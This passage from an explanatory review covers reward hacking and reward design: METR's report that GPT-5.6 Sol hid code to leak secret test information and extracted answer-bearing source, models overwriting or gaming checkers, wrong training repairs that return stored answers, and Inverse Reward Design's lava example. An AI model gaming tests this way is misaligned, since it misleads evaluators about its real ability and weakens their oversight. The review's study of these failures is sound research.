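Rajan told the models to cheat, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks whose rules did not allow it. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, though it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

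METR was trying to measure how long a task, in working time for a skilled person, the model could complete half the time. The answer depended on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its results show how the model behaves when a test has gaps, but not whether it learned that behavior from faulty tests in training.

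### Faulty tests in training

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways a wrong program can pass the tests during training. The tests may cover too little, or the model may use leaked information, for example by downloading the correct repair from the internet. Adding tests helps with poor coverage, but to prevent leaks, developers have to restrict what the model can access.

Some tests check whether a program's output is correct but not how the program produces it. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The models passed the unit tests by calling ready-made PyTorch modules instead.

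The training experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review had very different outcomes. In a study led by Helff, models had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only their predicted labels. One model learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward drifted away from the true one after about 250 steps. In a study led by Zhang, incomplete unit tests for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

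Giving a model access to the checker itself can be much worse. In a study led by Wu, a small model that could overwrite the program evaluating it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. But in similar experiments led by Khalifa, only two of eight runs learned to cheat when the models had not seen examples of cheating beforehand.

Rajan looked for wrong repairs in the published data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that learned by imitating 5,016 recorded repairs. Its developers had kept these repairs because they passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 repairs and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the original fix on a case in the bug report. A language model reviewed these and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong. One of the 60 detected the random numbers that the test used and returned stored answers.

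No person reviewed these judgements. A second model agreed with 56 of the 60 but marked 32 more as wrong. Rajan did not measure how the wrong repairs affected the trained model, but cites earlier work which found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Even a small share of wrong repairs may therefore matter.

### A written reward as evidence

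*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot treat a written reward as evidence about what the person who wrote it wants, rather than take it literally. That person usually has certain surroundings in mind and chooses a reward that works there. Inverse reinforcement learning treats a driver's route as evidence in much the same way.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, and makes the robot prefer dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which she never considered. If her reward gives lava a weight of zero, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through it.

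Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the surroundings she has in mind. Let w be her true weights, v the weights she writes, and μ(v) the feature totals of a robot that follows v in those surroundings. Then

P(Alice writes v, given w) ∝ exp( β × w · μ(v) )

where β describes how good she is at designing rewards. The robot knows v and works backwards to estimate w.

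There was no lava in those surroundings, so the lava total in μ(v) is zero for every reward she might have written. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from her reward, just as nothing could be learned about the new tunnel from the taxi recordings. But here the robot keeps track of its uncertainty instead of using an arbitrary weight.

Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and each square it crosses reduces its reward by 1. The direct path has 5 squares, 2 of them lava, and a detour has 11 squares of dirt.

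| Possible weight for lava | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −25 | −11 |
| 0 | −5 | −11 |
| +10 | 15 | −11 |
| Average | −5 | −11 |
| Worst case | −25 | −11 |

A robot that is uncertain about the true reward still drives through the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest, which goes around the lava.

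The exact calculation takes a lot of computing because it compares Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written. One shortcut turns her reward into imaginary demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under that reward in the original surroundings, treats that behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

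"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The maps Alice had in mind were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a second test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the method led the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed.

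The method also worked when the robot had no separate feature for lava and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, which misled the literal robot even more often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention. They suggest asking her about unfamiliar things. People can also provide more information by writing a separate reward for each of several settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combined such rewards by treating each as evidence of the intended reward, and found that this made designers' work easier and led to better behaviour.

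Inverse reward design would not have helped with the boat or the brick because, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, it assumes that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the original surroundings. The boat circled in the same game for which OpenAI had chosen the reward, so the method would have treated the circling as evidence of what people wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) does not assume that designers predict the learner's behaviour correctly. It traces some bad rewards to designers' false beliefs about the learner, and chooses questions for the designer based on which beliefs they might hold.

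### Written and learned goals compared

A programmer can read a written reward rule. Someone who read the scoring rules for CoastRunners would have seen that finishing the race earned no points directly. Nobody can read the billions of parameters in a visual reward model this way, so Luo and colleagues had to rescore thousands of attempts to find out how poorly Robometer distinguished one drawer from another.

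Someone reading a rule can see what it rewards, but not which behaviour will earn the most. The lagoon was part of the game's map, so someone who studied only the scoring rule would not have found it. Many written rewards also depend on a learned component. Alice's rule for her robot was simple, but in the hardest test, a trained classifier decided which squares counted as grass. A language model may also be able to read a test program if it can access the file, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows.

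The best argument for learning a goal from examples is that they include things nobody thinks to mention. People who demonstrate a boat race will finish it, even if nobody has listed finishing as a condition. Singh and colleagues' photographs showed a cloth lying over a box, while their hand-written distance for the gripper did not account for the cloth. But examples also contain accidents, such as the positions of the blocks in Żołna and colleagues' recordings, and a learner can mistake these for part of the goal. Accidental conditions are less likely in a written rule, because someone has to type them, although OpenAI's audit found many in software tests.

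Written rules are easier to correct than learned rewards. If someone adds the condition that the brick must be the right way up, flipping it never earns the reward again. Retraining a reward model on known exploits doesn't guarantee that they will stop earning reward, and the hacking continued when researchers tried it on counselling and creative writing tasks.

A correction to a rule can be wrong too, but people can often check it by running it. Rajan found that 61.9% of the extra tests that a language model wrote to block bad repairs also rejected the original, correct repair. The remedy is to keep a new test only if the correct repair passes it and the bad one fails. This filter produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. But checking a correction doesn't show that the rule is complete. Engineers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks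 in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Those repairs took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes for each task they changed. Ibarz and colleagues' full labelling schedule for one Atari game took about nine hours, and Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task needed 80 photographs and 75 answers to queries. The figures come from very different tasks, so they don't show which approach takes less work in general. Written rules for robots may also need extra sensors, while the examples collected for a general-purpose reward model can serve many tasks if the model works on new ones.

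Exact tests are possible when the entire result is inside a computer and people agree on what counts as correct. A final numerical answer and a proof of a given formal statement both meet these conditions. Most programs meet them only partly, because tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. Luo and colleagues could use a simulated drawer's exact position as their completion signal, but measuring a real drawer's position would require a sensor. No one has an exact test for a poem, so a learned reward or a person has to judge it.

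The usual objection to rewarding only an exact test of success is that the learner passes it too rarely to learn from it. Demonstrations can solve this problem without being used to define the goal. Popov and colleagues eventually went back to their simplest rule, which gave a reward only for stacked bricks. They started each practice attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began close to success. In all their training runs, the arm then learned to stack within a million steps, and there was no lifting reward that it could earn by flipping the brick. A person's demonstrations could also supply the starting points.
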